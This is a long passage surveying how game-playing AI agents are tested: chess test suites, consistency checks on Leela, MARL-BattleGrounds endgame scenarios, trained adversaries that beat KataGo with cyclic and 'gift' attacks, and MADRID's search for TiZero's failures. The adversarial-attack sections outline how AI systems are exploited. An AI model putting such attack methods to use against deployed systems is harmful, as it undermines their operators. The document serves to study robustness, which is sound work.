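A good score on a suite also doesn't guarantee good play. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* page, solving test positions may indicate particular skills but doesn't necessarily go with playing strength. *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited* (1989), about an older suite, describes other factors, such as how well a program uses its time, as far more critical to strength. A suite that sets the thinking time for each position can't measure time use. In early reports on STS, some testers found that scores closely followed engines' strength, but Mayer, in *STS 1.0 revisited*, ran several engines on the first theme and found the relationship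 unclear.

The older suite was still useful to programmers. Its positions on pawn levers, which are pawn moves that challenge enemy pawns, showed them how much a program needs to know about pawn structure. Its harder tactical positions led them to make programs look further ahead along forced sequences. An overall rating would not have pointed to either improvement.

### Positions chosen to defeat engines

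Strong engines now solve almost all the older positions, so researchers look for harder ones. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested versions of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by self-play and chooses moves using a neural network and a search of possible continuations. They also trained a team of ten AlphaZero players that share one network, and rewarded nine of them for reaching different positions from the others. For each puzzle, every player proposes a move, and a fixed rule picks one player based on the estimates from the players' searches.

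The table shows the percentage of each puzzle set that they solved, with two versions of the engine Stockfish for comparison. AlphaZero searched 100 million continuations per position, and Stockfish had a comparable 20 minutes per move.

| Puzzle set | Puzzles | AlphaZero | Diverse team | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS (shorter version) | 1,088 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
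| Lichess | 560 | 93.7 | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 66.0 | 77.6 | 73.9 | 87.6 |
| Penrose | 53 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 32.2 | 56.6 |
| Challenge | 15 | 30.0 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 51.3 |

The programs' scores barely differ on the first two sets. Stockfish's near-perfect scores on them are also weak evidence, because the people who compiled the sets used Stockfish to check the answers.

The programs score differently on the harder puzzle sets, but their order does not match their playing strength. AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish 8 in matches, yet it solved fewer of the Hard Talkchess and Challenge puzzles. The diverse team improved on AlphaZero in both puzzles and games. It solved about 23 more Hard Talkchess puzzles and gained 50 Elo points in games against AlphaZero when the researchers chose the best player for each opening. Its gain of 12 percentage points on the Challenge set amounts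 to fewer than two puzzles, because the set has only 15.

The Penrose set tests how well a program evaluates a position instead of which move it chooses. In one of its positions, Black has far more pieces, but they can't break through, so the game is a draw. White has only two legal moves and both draw, so any program would pass a test based on the move. The researchers therefore asked for the expected result, where 0 is a loss, 0.5 a draw and 1 a win, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.25 of the correct value.

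Zahavy and colleagues tested why these positions are hard by letting a smaller version of AlphaZero start half of its self-play games from the puzzles, without giving it the solutions. Its score rose from 12% to 76% on the Challenge set and from 4% to 96% on the Penrose set. The starting figures are uncertain, because other results in the same paper put AlphaZero at 29% and 41% with the same amount of search. The percentages for the Challenge set also correspond to 17 puzzles, not the stated 15. But even a rise from 41% to 96% would be large, so AlphaZero could learn to solve these positions, and they were hard because its ordinary self-play games had rarely or never included anything like them.

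Training on the puzzles did not teach AlphaZero a general skill, however. After training on 36 Penrose positions, it solved 88% of 17 others chosen at random, but the training set included close variations of those test positions. When the researchers held out one famous position and all its variations, AlphaZero solved 12% of the held-out positions. A tester who publishes a set of hard positions should therefore expect later agents to pass it by training on similar ones.

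### Contradictions where nobody knows the answer

In most chess positions, nobody knows the correct evaluation, but a tester can still find contradictions in an engine's evaluations. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this form of metamorphic testing on Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

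Some checks follow from the rules. If a player has only one legal move, the engine's rating of the position should be the same before and after it. The rating also shouldn't change if the two sides' pieces are swapped, or if a board with no pawns and no castling is rotated. In another check, the rating should stay about the same after the engine's recommended move is played.

Leela was consistent in the great majority of cases. Its ratings differed by more than 0.5, half the distance between a draw and a win, in 0.03% of 400,000 tests of recommended moves and 0.09% of 200,000 tests of rotated or reflected boards. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, which allowed White to force mate, it gave Black no chance. Random sampling rarely finds such cases. When Leela had a larger search budget, a genetic algorithm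 that evolved positions to make its ratings inconsistent found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling.

A contradiction proves that at least one of the two ratings is wrong, but not which one, or whether the error would lose a game. It may also disappear if the engine searches for longer. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study of Stockfish and concluded that the method is not yet effective for finding faults in that engine. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the repeat study reproduced the contradictions under the original conditions, where Stockfish searched only ten half-moves ahead, but found Stockfish much more consistent with deeper searches and positions from real games. Eight times as much search reduced Leela's failures too, but only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

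Like other metamorphic tests, these checks also miss consistent errors, which an answer key would expose.

### MARL-BattleGrounds: eight nearly lost positions

Each full team in MARL-BattleGrounds has a Mage, a Warrior, a Hunter, a Rogue and a Priest. The Mage has the strongest ordinary attack but the least health, and the Warrior has the most health. The Hunter sees and shoots furthest, the Rogue moves fastest, and the Priest can't attack but is the only one who can heal. Each also has one powerful ability that it can use every 30 ticks. In each tick, every agent makes one decision, all at the same time. A kill earns a point, or two if the victim dies near its own end of the map, and the first team to 20 points wins.

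Hawili and colleagues designed eight scenarios that resemble chess endgame puzzles. Each starts near the end of a game that the tested team has almost lost, and in seven of them the enemy needs only one more kill. The tested team has five ticks to win, or ten in one scenario, against a scripted controller that reacts to what it sees. Each scenario has its own arena, which none of the teams saw in training.

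Every scenario comes with a winning line. Automated checks replay the line tick by tick against the controller, and in four scenarios they also change one key move and confirm that the result changes.

The researchers ran a separate tournament between six trained teams and three scripted controllers. Every pair played 200 ordinary games on five maps kept out of training, swapping ends between paired games. A team trained with recurrent IPPO came first. IPPO is a version of PPO in which each agent learns to estimate future reward from its own observations, and the recurrent version has a memory. The team's Elo rating was 1,441 against a field average of 1,200, so it should win about 80% of decided games against an average entrant. It won 579 of its 600 games against the scripted controllers.

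The tournament compares nine finished systems. Each trained team came from a single long training run, so the ratings are weaker evidence about which training method is best.

#### Scenario 6, move by move

In Scenario 6, the tested team has a Mage, a Hunter and a Priest, and the enemy has a Mage, a Warrior and a Rogue. The score is 17–19 with five ticks left, so the tested team needs three points and must not lose anyone. Its Priest has 1 health point, and its Hunter has 7 and stands next to the enemy Rogue, whose ordinary attack does 12 damage.

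In the winning line, the Mage spends the first tick on Burst, leaving four ticks for three kills. Burst raises the Mage's damage by 50% for the next five ticks. Combined with its permanent 15% bonus, this raises its ordinary attack from 13 to 13 × 1.15 × 1.5 = 22.4 points, before any protection the target has.

The Hunter traps the Rogue. A trapped enemy can't act for four ticks, but any damage frees it, so the Hunter then has to stop attacking. The Priest uses every heal on the Hunter. The game adds up damage and healing before it checks who has died, so a heal of 8 in the same tick is enough to save the Hunter from one ordinary attack by the Rogue.

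The Hunter then serves as bait. The enemy Warrior charges it for 20 damage, which the Hunter survives only because of the earlier heals. The Mage kills the enemy Mage and the trapped Rogue, and finishes off the Warrior after the charge.

### 23 wins in 18,432 games

Each of the nine systems played each scenario 256 times. Together they won 23 of 18,432 games, all in the first three scenarios. A team that picked legal actions at random won 2 of 2,048. No system did significantly better than random play in any scenario.

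| Tested team | Scenario 1: wins | Scenario 1: draws | Scenario 1: losses | Wins in the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent IPPO | 7 | 160 | 89 | 0 |
| Recurrent MAPPO | 3 | 200 | 53 | 0 |
| IPPO without memory | 8 | 148 | 100 | 3 |
| MAPPO without memory | 1 | 208 | 47 | 1 |
| QMIX | 0 | 0 | 256 | 0 |
| PQN-VDN (another Q-learning method) | 0 | 256 | 0 | 0 |
| Each scripted controller | 0 | 256 | 0 | 0 |
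| Random actions | 2 | 92 | 162 | 0 |

The 18,432 games provide less evidence than that many different games would. Five of the nine systems are deterministic, as are the game's rules and the controllers, so each of those five played the same game 256 times in each scenario. Together they contributed 40 different games, and the other four systems contributed 8,192.

The comparison with random play also depends on how the games are grouped. Over all eight scenarios, IPPO without memory won 11 games and random play won 2. On its own, that difference would be significant (p ≈ 0.02), but one such result among several systems could easily be luck. Even if the difference is real, IPPO without memory won only half a percent of its games, so it has not learned to solve the scenarios.

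In Scenarios 2 and 5 to 8, the nine systems and the random team lost 12,793 games, 12,767 of them within two ticks. The enemy killed the weakest teammate it could reach. This was the Hunter in 98.3% of the losses in Scenario 6, and a Priest with 1 health point in 97.0% of the losses in Scenario 5 and 99.9% in Scenario 8. The Priest's strongest heal isn't ready until the third tick, so a team has to save its weak member through positioning and timing.

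The systems' results differ much only in Scenario 1, and the difference comes from draws. If a draw counted as half a win, each scripted controller would score 50% and recurrent IPPO 34%, although the controllers came last in the tournament. But each controller's score comes from a single repeated game, so this is weak evidence that the controllers are better at surviving.

### What failing a scenario shows

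A test that everyone fails can't rank the entrants. The tournament separated the nine systems clearly, but in most of the scenarios the top-rated team and the bottom-rated controller both scored zero. The hard chess sets are more useful for comparing programs because the programs solve some positions and miss others.

The failures are also hard to trace to a cause. Hawili and colleagues listed ten skills and marked which ones each scenario requires. Scenario 6 requires eight. Every scenario requires anticipating teammates, anticipating opponents and choosing where to stand, so a team that lacks any one of these skills could fail all eight scenarios. A team that loses its Hunter in the first two ticks also never reaches the later part of the plan, so we can't tell from its defeat whether it would have left the trapped Rogue alone.

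Starting the game at later points along the winning line would help a tester find where a team goes wrong. If the team can win Scenario 6 from the last tick but not from the one before, the tester knows to examine the decision made at that earlier tick. Zahavy and colleagues used the same idea in training, and adding later positions from the Challenge puzzles raised AlphaZero's score from 76% to 88%. A tester could also give the Hunter full health and check whether the team then sets the trap and respects it.

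#### A line that works against one controller

The known winning lines are also weaker than a forced mate in chess, because each one works against one particular controller. In Scenario 6, the winning line depends on the enemy Warrior taking the bait. If the Warrior charged the Priest instead, the Priest would die even if it had just healed itself, and the enemy would win. In a game where both sides move at once, there may be no plan that wins against every opponent, so a team could make the best possible choice against an unpredictable enemy and still fail the scenario.

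This only partly excuses the trained teams. They had met the two controllers in about 5% of their training games, so they had some chance to learn how the controllers behave. Also, when every cautious plan loses, a team should try the risky one that wins if the Warrior takes the bait.

Replaying a line against the other two scripted controllers and the six trained teams could show how much it depends on the controller it was written for. If the line beats most of them, failing the scenario suggests a general weakness. If it beats only the original controller, the scenario mainly tests how well a team can predict that controller.

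#### Could anyone find the winning line?

A winning line proves that a win is possible, but not that a good player could find it in time. Knott and colleagues checked their Overcooked tests with a capable planner, which passed most of them. Hawili and colleagues report no comparable check with either a search program or a person who had not seen the answers.

The known winning lines in Scenario 1 take three ticks, and the tested team starts with three living agents, so each line involves nine choices. If each agent had ten options per tick, random play would follow a particular line about once in a billion games. The random team won two of its 256 games, so there must be many other ways to win, and the trained teams usually missed them all. Nobody won a game in Scenarios 4 to 8, so the results don't show whether winning lines there are merely hard to find or extremely rare.

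Search could help settle this, since the game and the controllers are deterministic and a program can test any plan exactly. Testing every plan would be impractical because each agent has up to 198 combinations of movement and ability per tick, which gives three agents almost eight million joint choices, including illegal ones. A program that explored only promising plans might still find wins, and if it found them quickly, the teams' failures would look worse. Skilled players who had never seen the scenarios would be an even better comparison.

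### Unfamiliar teammates, a language model and an expert

Hawili and colleagues also tested the tournament winner with unfamiliar teammates. They replaced one of its five agents at a time with the agent of the same class from another trained team, and played each new team against all nine tournament entrants from the same starting positions. Of the 25 replacements, 24 made the team worse by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game, and four of them made it lose more games than it won.

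Replacements that stood further from their teammates usually hurt the team more, probably because many of the team's healing and protective effects work only at short range. The other four agents hardly changed where they stood, so they did not adapt to the newcomer. A high tournament rating did not mean that an agent would work well with new teammates. PQN-VDN came second in the tournament, but its agents were among the most harmful replacements.

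A team run by Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, failed much more obviously. The model controlled each agent separately, with its reasoning mode off and no memory of earlier ticks. The team won none of its 90 games against the nine entrants and none of its 2,048 scenario games. In the 90 games, 99.97% of the model's replies were legal, but about 95% of those chose no attack. The scenarios added little, because the ordinary games had already shown that the team hardly fought. The results also give little indication of how a larger model with reasoning and memory would do.

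The game's lead developer, controlling all five characters, did far better, beating recurrent IPPO 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1. None of the other tournament entrants had beaten it by more than 14 points in 960 games on the same maps. The top-rated team in the tournament was therefore still well short of the best possible play.

But the contest favored the player, who had designed the game, had more than 20 years of experience with similar ones, and could think for as long as they liked before each move. Like the agents, the player saw only what their own team could see, but they controlled all five characters, while each trained agent had to choose separately. Three games against one expert show that the top team can lose badly, but not how it would do against an ordinary player.

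The expert also joined four of the winner's agents as their Mage. This mixed team won two of three games against PQN-VDN, and its results were within the normal range for recurrent IPPO, but the expert gave the partnership the lowest possible ratings for fluency, trust and predictability. The game results alone would not have shown this problem, though the ratings come from one person after three games.

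Comparing recurrent IPPO with the recordings of the expert's three wins reveals a more specific weakness in how it times special abilities. The expert used the Mage's Burst 15 times, 14 of them with an enemy in reach, while recurrent IPPO used it 16 times, never with an enemy in reach. Burst lasts several ticks, so using it just before an enemy arrives could be sensible, but the agent's Mage did less damage per tick during its Bursts than at other times. Recurrent IPPO also used 51% of its team's special abilities on the first tick they were ready, compared with 25% for the expert.

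A much simpler test than Scenario 6 could target this weakness. The tester could start the Mage with Burst ready and no enemy nearby, have a scripted enemy walk into reach ten ticks later, and check whether the Mage still has Burst available or has only just used it. Varying the enemy's arrival time would show whether the Mage responds to the enemy or just uses Burst as soon as it can.

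## What fixed tests cannot show about a competitor

The scripted enemy in the proposed Burst test walks into reach after ten ticks, whatever the Mage does. An opponent that adapts might notice that the Mage uses Burst as soon as it can, wait for the effect to run out, and then attack. Because opponents have a reason to look for weaknesses the testers missed, passing a fixed test is weaker evidence of robustness in a competitive game than in a cooperative cooking game.

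### When no single move is right

Fetching the onion in the Overcooked test is right with any partner. Rock-paper-scissors has no such move. Suppose an agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and earns +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A tester writes three tests, each with an opponent that always makes the same move:

| Opponent always plays | Agent wins | Agent loses | Agent's average score |
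|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 20% | +0.1 |
| Paper | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Scissors | 50% | 30% | +0.2 |

The three scores average zero, as they would for any policy, because every move beats one of these opponents, loses to another and draws with the third. An agent that always plays rock gets the same average as one that plays each move a third of the time. If the tester had forgotten the opponent that plays paper, the agent being tested would have come out ahead in both remaining tests.

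Exploitability does separate these agents. If u(π′, π) is the expected reward of an opponent with policy π′ against an agent with policy π, then

exploitability(π) = max u(π′, π) − v,

where the maximum is over all possible opponents and v is what the opponent would get if both sides played optimally. In rock-paper-scissors v is zero. The best reply to the agent in the table is to play paper every time, which earns 0.3, so its exploitability is 0.3. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, and one that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

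That last agent averages zero against everybody, so it would still fail a test that requires it to beat the opponent who always plays scissors. Whether this failure is a fault depends on whether its designer wants an agent that nobody can exploit or one that exploits weak opponents. Both are reasonable goals, and they call for different moves in the same situation.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent for two small poker games that looks back over many earlier hands and learns to exploit an opponent's mistakes. The agent won significantly more against flawed hand-written players and stayed competitive against equilibrium strategies, which no opponent can exploit. For an agent like this, a single-hand test has no right answer, because calling a large bet is correct against a habitual bluffer but wrong against a cautious player. A tester could supply the missing information by having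 the agent play 50 hands against a scripted bluffer, then check whether it calls.

This makes the test fair, but it doesn't check whether the agent can handle an opponent who changes strategy. An opponent could bluff for 50 hands to teach the agent to call, then bet only with strong cards. Testing for that would require a second script in which the opponent changes its habits, and a third in which it changes back.

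The worst of the three test scores in the table, −0.3, gives the agent's exploitability exactly, while their average is useless for measuring it. Against a fixed policy, some opponent that always makes the same move does at least as well as any opponent that mixes moves, and there are only three such single-move opponents. A fixed suite can therefore measure exploitability exactly if it includes every opponent worth trying and the tester reports the worst result, but a large game has too many of these opponents to list.

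### Training an opponent to find the weakness

Instead of relying on fixed tests, a tester can freeze the agent's policy and train a second agent, an "exploiter", solely to beat it. If the exploiter wins, it has found a real weakness, but a loss doesn't rule one out, because a better exploiter might have won. The result is therefore only a lower bound on exploitability.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this check to policies from several training methods for a two-player game. A policy trained only in a single-player version was easier to exploit than almost all the others. League training and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which both train an agent against a growing collection of opponents, made policies harder to exploit. But with enough training, the exploiter beat the policies from every method more than half the time.

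The best-known attack of this kind was on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a group comes off the board when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by self-play and chooses moves with a neural network and a search. The size of the search is the number of "visits" per move, and 64 are enough to make recent versions superhuman.

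*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained from scratch against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its output in any position but had no access to its weights. An untrained network would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the adversary started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

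The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that kept KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

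A unit test built from this failure would now have passed every time. But when the researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program, the new adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often didn't detect the threat until one move before the capture.

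The "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search made KataGo harder to beat, but at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

A human can carry out the attack too. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

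Many enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness. Ordinary use by skilled people was evidently a poor substitute for searching for weaknesses.

### Repairs and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later added positions that Go players had found. The original adversary did steadily worse, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

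Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **Training on known positions.** They attacked KataGo's official networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on cyclic positions for much longer.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** They trained an adversary against KataGo, then trained KataGo to beat that adversary, and went through nine rounds of this.
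- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make it bad at judging large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on. The December 2023 network never lost to the original cyclic adversary. The final program from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the earlier adversaries. New adversaries did far better:

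| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
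| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was a new kind of attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones because it predicts that it will take one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks such moves as illegal.

Most of the other new attacks were variations on the old one. The rings differed in size, position, and the stones inside them. Humans find all the versions about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had learned to handle the versions it had seen without learning the general idea. AlphaZero's training on the Penrose chess positions had a similar result.

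Anyone who relied on a fixed test of only the original ring would have concluded in 2023 that the problem was solved. A better test would vary the ring's size, its place on the board and the group inside it, and keep some combinations out of training. Such a test would have exposed the incomplete repair, but not the gift attack, which does not involve rings.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic attack in the second row of the table won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits instead of 4,096. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Learning to resist any one fixed attack also took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. The results show that resisting the known attacks was poor evidence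 of resisting the next one. They don't prove that repairs always fail, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

Comparisons between defended agents have the same problem. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attackers, which tamper with an agent's observations instead of playing against it. It listed the strongest 5% of attackers (about 22) against each defence, and the lists had little overlap. If a tester picks the attackers that did the most damage to agent A and tries them on agent B, B will probably look more robust than it is.

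### Where the Go programs stand in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these attacks on KataGo's networks of 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how vulnerable those networks are. They have improved at ordinary play. KataGo's developers released a transformer-based design in the summer of 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed. This improvement doesn't show that the weakness has been fixed, because the vision transformer of 2024 also played at the level of top humans, given enough search, and still lost most of its games to a cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues left open whether a much deeper vision transformer would do better.

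People can also sometimes beat KataGo by playing well. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won two games out of three with a two-stone head start, as 观察者网 (Guancha) reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game he avoided complicated fights, protected his territory and won by 11.5 points. Although KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and Shin had five hours, Korean commentators had thought he would do well to win one game. By contrast, an expert using the cyclic trick had beaten KataGo's predecessor after giving it a nine-stone head start.

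### Strength that does not add up to a ranking

The Go adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they lose to amateurs. Earlier theoretical work had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, so that among very strong players the better one usually beats the weaker one. Wang and colleagues offer their result as a counterexample.

Elo ratings cannot represent such a circle. The adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a rating about 600 points higher. If KataGo wins 99% of its games against some amateur, a lead of about 800 points, the adversary should be about 1,400 points ahead of the amateur and win 99.97% of their games, but it actually loses to the amateur. No three ratings can fit all three results, and any fitted ratings would depend mainly on who played whom most often.

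Pass rates have a related weakness. Suppose agent A handles situation X correctly 90% of the time and situation Y 20% of the time, while agent B handles each correctly 60% of the time. If passing a situation means winning the game, their results depend on the opponent:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two pass rates | 55% | 60% |
| Wins against an opponent whose games lead to X 80% of the time | 76% | 60% |
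| Wins against an opponent who always brings about Y | 20% | 60% |

B has the higher average pass rate, but A wins more against the first opponent. No weighting of the two tests gives a ranking that holds against both opponents. The separate pass rates do predict the results against each opponent if the tester knows how often that opponent's games lead to X and to Y. Publishing the separate rates is more useful than publishing their sum, which hides the weakness in Y, as a single tournament rating would.

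### Positions that may never arise

The designer of a competitive agent can dismiss a failed test by arguing that the position never comes up in strong play. Sometimes that is a good defence. A chess program that mishandles a board with nine queens, for example, loses very few games because of it. Designers can raise the same objection to tests that use invented positions, such as the endgame scenarios in MARL-BattleGrounds, or that place players at random.

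Wang and colleagues use a version of this argument against a study by other researchers, who found that KataGo played badly after they added two chosen moves to the board. The attack worked when KataGo used fewer than 50 visits. But one of the added moves was KataGo's own, so the game record included a move that KataGo would not have chosen. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves could also win much more simply, for example by making it resign.

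The cyclic attack cannot be dismissed on the grounds that the positions it exploits are rare. The adversary showed that an opponent can bring about a ring-shaped group in nearly every game, starting from an empty board and playing only legal moves. A tester who had thought of such groups in 2021, before the attack, and found that KataGo misjudged them might well have been told that they hardly ever occur. That was a fair description of ordinary games, and a frequency count would have supported it.

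The harm from a failure depends on how often the situation comes up, and an opponent, unlike a neutral partner, may deliberately bring it about. A tester can estimate how often an opponent could do this by training one whose only reward is for reaching the failed position from the normal start of the game. If it gets there in 60% of games, the failure matters a great deal. If it never gets there, the agent may be safe because its earlier moves avoid the position, although a better-trained opponent might still find a way.

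This is also a reason to test the agent in full games from the start, as well as in single positions. A football team that defends corners badly but almost never concedes one has a smaller problem than its pass rate on corners suggests. If its developers retrain it to attack more and it starts to concede corners, it will let in more goals from them, even though its pass rate stays the same.

### Why cooperation is different

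Training an opponent to beat the agent is a natural test in a competitive game because a real opponent has the same goal. Even an opponent that exploits the agent's every weakness is playing the game as intended.

Knott and colleagues ruled out searching for the most harmful partner in Overcooked-AI, because a partner that blocks the serving area all game would reduce any agent's score to zero, however good the agent is. They also doubted that restricting the adversary would help, because a partner restricted enough to leave the serving area free might no longer resemble real people. Somebody therefore has to judge which partners are realistic and how the agent should act with them.

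*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) automates part of that judgement by letting the adversary harm the team only through behaviour that would make sense with some possible partner. This rules out standing in front of the serving area all game, which wouldn't make sense with any partner. In a game about collecting coins, an unrestricted adversary reduced every tested agent's score to zero by refusing to collect any. The restricted adversaries couldn't do this, and agents trained for robustness did much better against them than other agents did.

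One restricted adversary also exposed a fault in the tested agent, which assumed that two players who met would go around each other clockwise. With a partner who expected something else, each waited for the other to move aside, and both got stuck. Knott and colleagues left this kind of mismatch out of their suite because neither player is clearly wrong. Requiring partners to be sensible to somebody is weaker than requiring them to resemble people, so a tester would still need human judgement to decide whether anyone is likely to pass anticlockwise.

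### MADRID: searching for situations instead of opponents

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, a method for two-sided team games that falls between writing test positions by hand and training an exploiter. It keeps the opposing policy fixed and searches for starting situations in which a trained team plays worse than it should. Like the searches described earlier, it makes small changes to promising starts, but it also keeps the starts varied and uses a different standard of failure.

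That standard is regret. Let V(A, B) be the expected result for team A when it plays team B from a given start, with 1 if A scores first, −1 if B does, and 0 if nobody scores in time. If T is the tested team and R is another team, called the reference policy, MADRID estimates the regret as

V(R, T) − V(T, T).

R and T each play the same side from the same starting position against the same opponent, and the regret is how much better R does. A start from which nobody could score gives a regret of zero, so the search doesn't collect such positions. The self-play term is zero in a symmetric game, but it need not be zero here because the starting positions can favour one side.

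Suppose R scores in three of four games and nobody scores in the fourth. Then V(R, T) is 0.75. When T takes over R's side, it concedes a goal in one game and nobody scores in the other three, so V(T, T) is −0.25. The estimated regret is 0.75 − (−0.25) = 1, and the highest possible value is 2.

The tested team was TiZero, the leading system for the full eleven-a-side version of Google Research Football, which had trained for 45 days on a large cluster of computers. A starting situation consists of the positions of the ball and of 20 players, with both goalkeepers left to the game's own software. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. It uses 51 reference policies, of which 48 are saved versions of TiZero from earlier in its training and three are the game's built-in programs at easy, medium and hard settings. That makes 8,160 combinations of cell and reference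 policy, and the archive has room for one situation in each. The search then works as follows:

1. Fill part of the archive with random situations and estimate the regret of each.
2. Pick a saved situation, along with its reference policy, and move the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Estimate the regret in the new situation from four repetitions, each lasting at most 128 steps. (A full match lasts 3,000.)
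4. Look up the cell that the ball is now in. Save the new situation there if the cell is empty for that reference policy or holds one with lower regret.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The method, called MAP-Elites, compares each situation only with others in the same cell, so a severe failure in front of one goal can't replace a milder one in midfield. Samvelyan and colleagues used a refined version that is better at choosing which situations to change.

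### What MADRID found in TiZero

In randomly sampled situations, average regret was slightly below zero, meaning TiZero did a little better than the reference policies. A tester using only those situations would have found no problem on average. But in about 90% of the situations saved by the search, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policy scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, even though each game was short.

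Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the situations with the highest regret and described what went wrong:

- TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick. The reference policies ran at the goal instead and scored.
- Its players sometimes shot into their own goal with nobody forcing them to.
- Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents rather than tackle them. In one example, a slow-moving attacker walked past three of them and scored.
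- Its attackers shot from narrow angles when they could first have moved towards the centre.
- It seldom passed to a teammate in a better position to score, which even the easy built-in program did consistently.

These descriptions are about as specific as the entries in the Overcooked suite. Nobody had to think of them in advance, but people did have to watch the recordings to write them. The regret figure shows that another team would have done better, but not why. It also doesn't show whether the fault lies in TiZero's attacking or its defending, because TiZero plays on both sides of the comparison. The slow attacker scored because TiZero defends badly against slow attackers, and the regret is high because TiZero, in the attacker's place, does not know how to exploit that weakness.

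MADRID usually underestimates regret, because true regret compares the tested team with the best possible one, which nobody has. Like MPTCS, it misses any mistake that the tested team and all the reference policies share. Most of the reference policies are earlier versions of TiZero and are likely to play in similar ways. The later, stronger versions revealed more serious weaknesses than the early ones, which suggests that a still better team would reveal more. Finding such a team will get harder as TiZero's successors improve. Go testers would have a similar problem with KataGo, since there is no stronger public program to use as the reference. The trained adversaries avoid this problem because they only have to beat KataGo.

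Luck can also make a search report a weakness that doesn't exist. Suppose both teams are equally good in some situation and each has a 25% chance of scoring from it. With four games each, R will appear to have a regret advantage of 0.75 or more about 1.8% of the time. In a search of 1,000 such situations, about 18 would reach that threshold by chance, and the search would keep them because it selects the highest scores. The tester can remove most of these false results by replaying each saved situation in new games before calling it a weakness.

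Finally, some of the situations may never occur in a match. MADRID can place 20 players anywhere, but an opponent cannot arrange TiZero's own players. Any opponent can choose to run slowly with the ball, and so can exploit that weakness in every match. An own goal that happens only with a certain arrangement of defenders might have almost no effect on TiZero's results.

### What a lost match leaves out

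Trained exploiters and searches find failures that fixed tests miss, but they don't replace fixed tests. A lost match shows that something went wrong somewhere in a few hundred moves. In the record of a cyclic attack, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays high until almost the end, and an expert had to study the games to work out that the program had misjudged a ring of stones. Once someone has identified the error, a fixed test can check for it by giving the program a position with such a ring and recording whether it saves the group. The test also has a name that a developer can understand.

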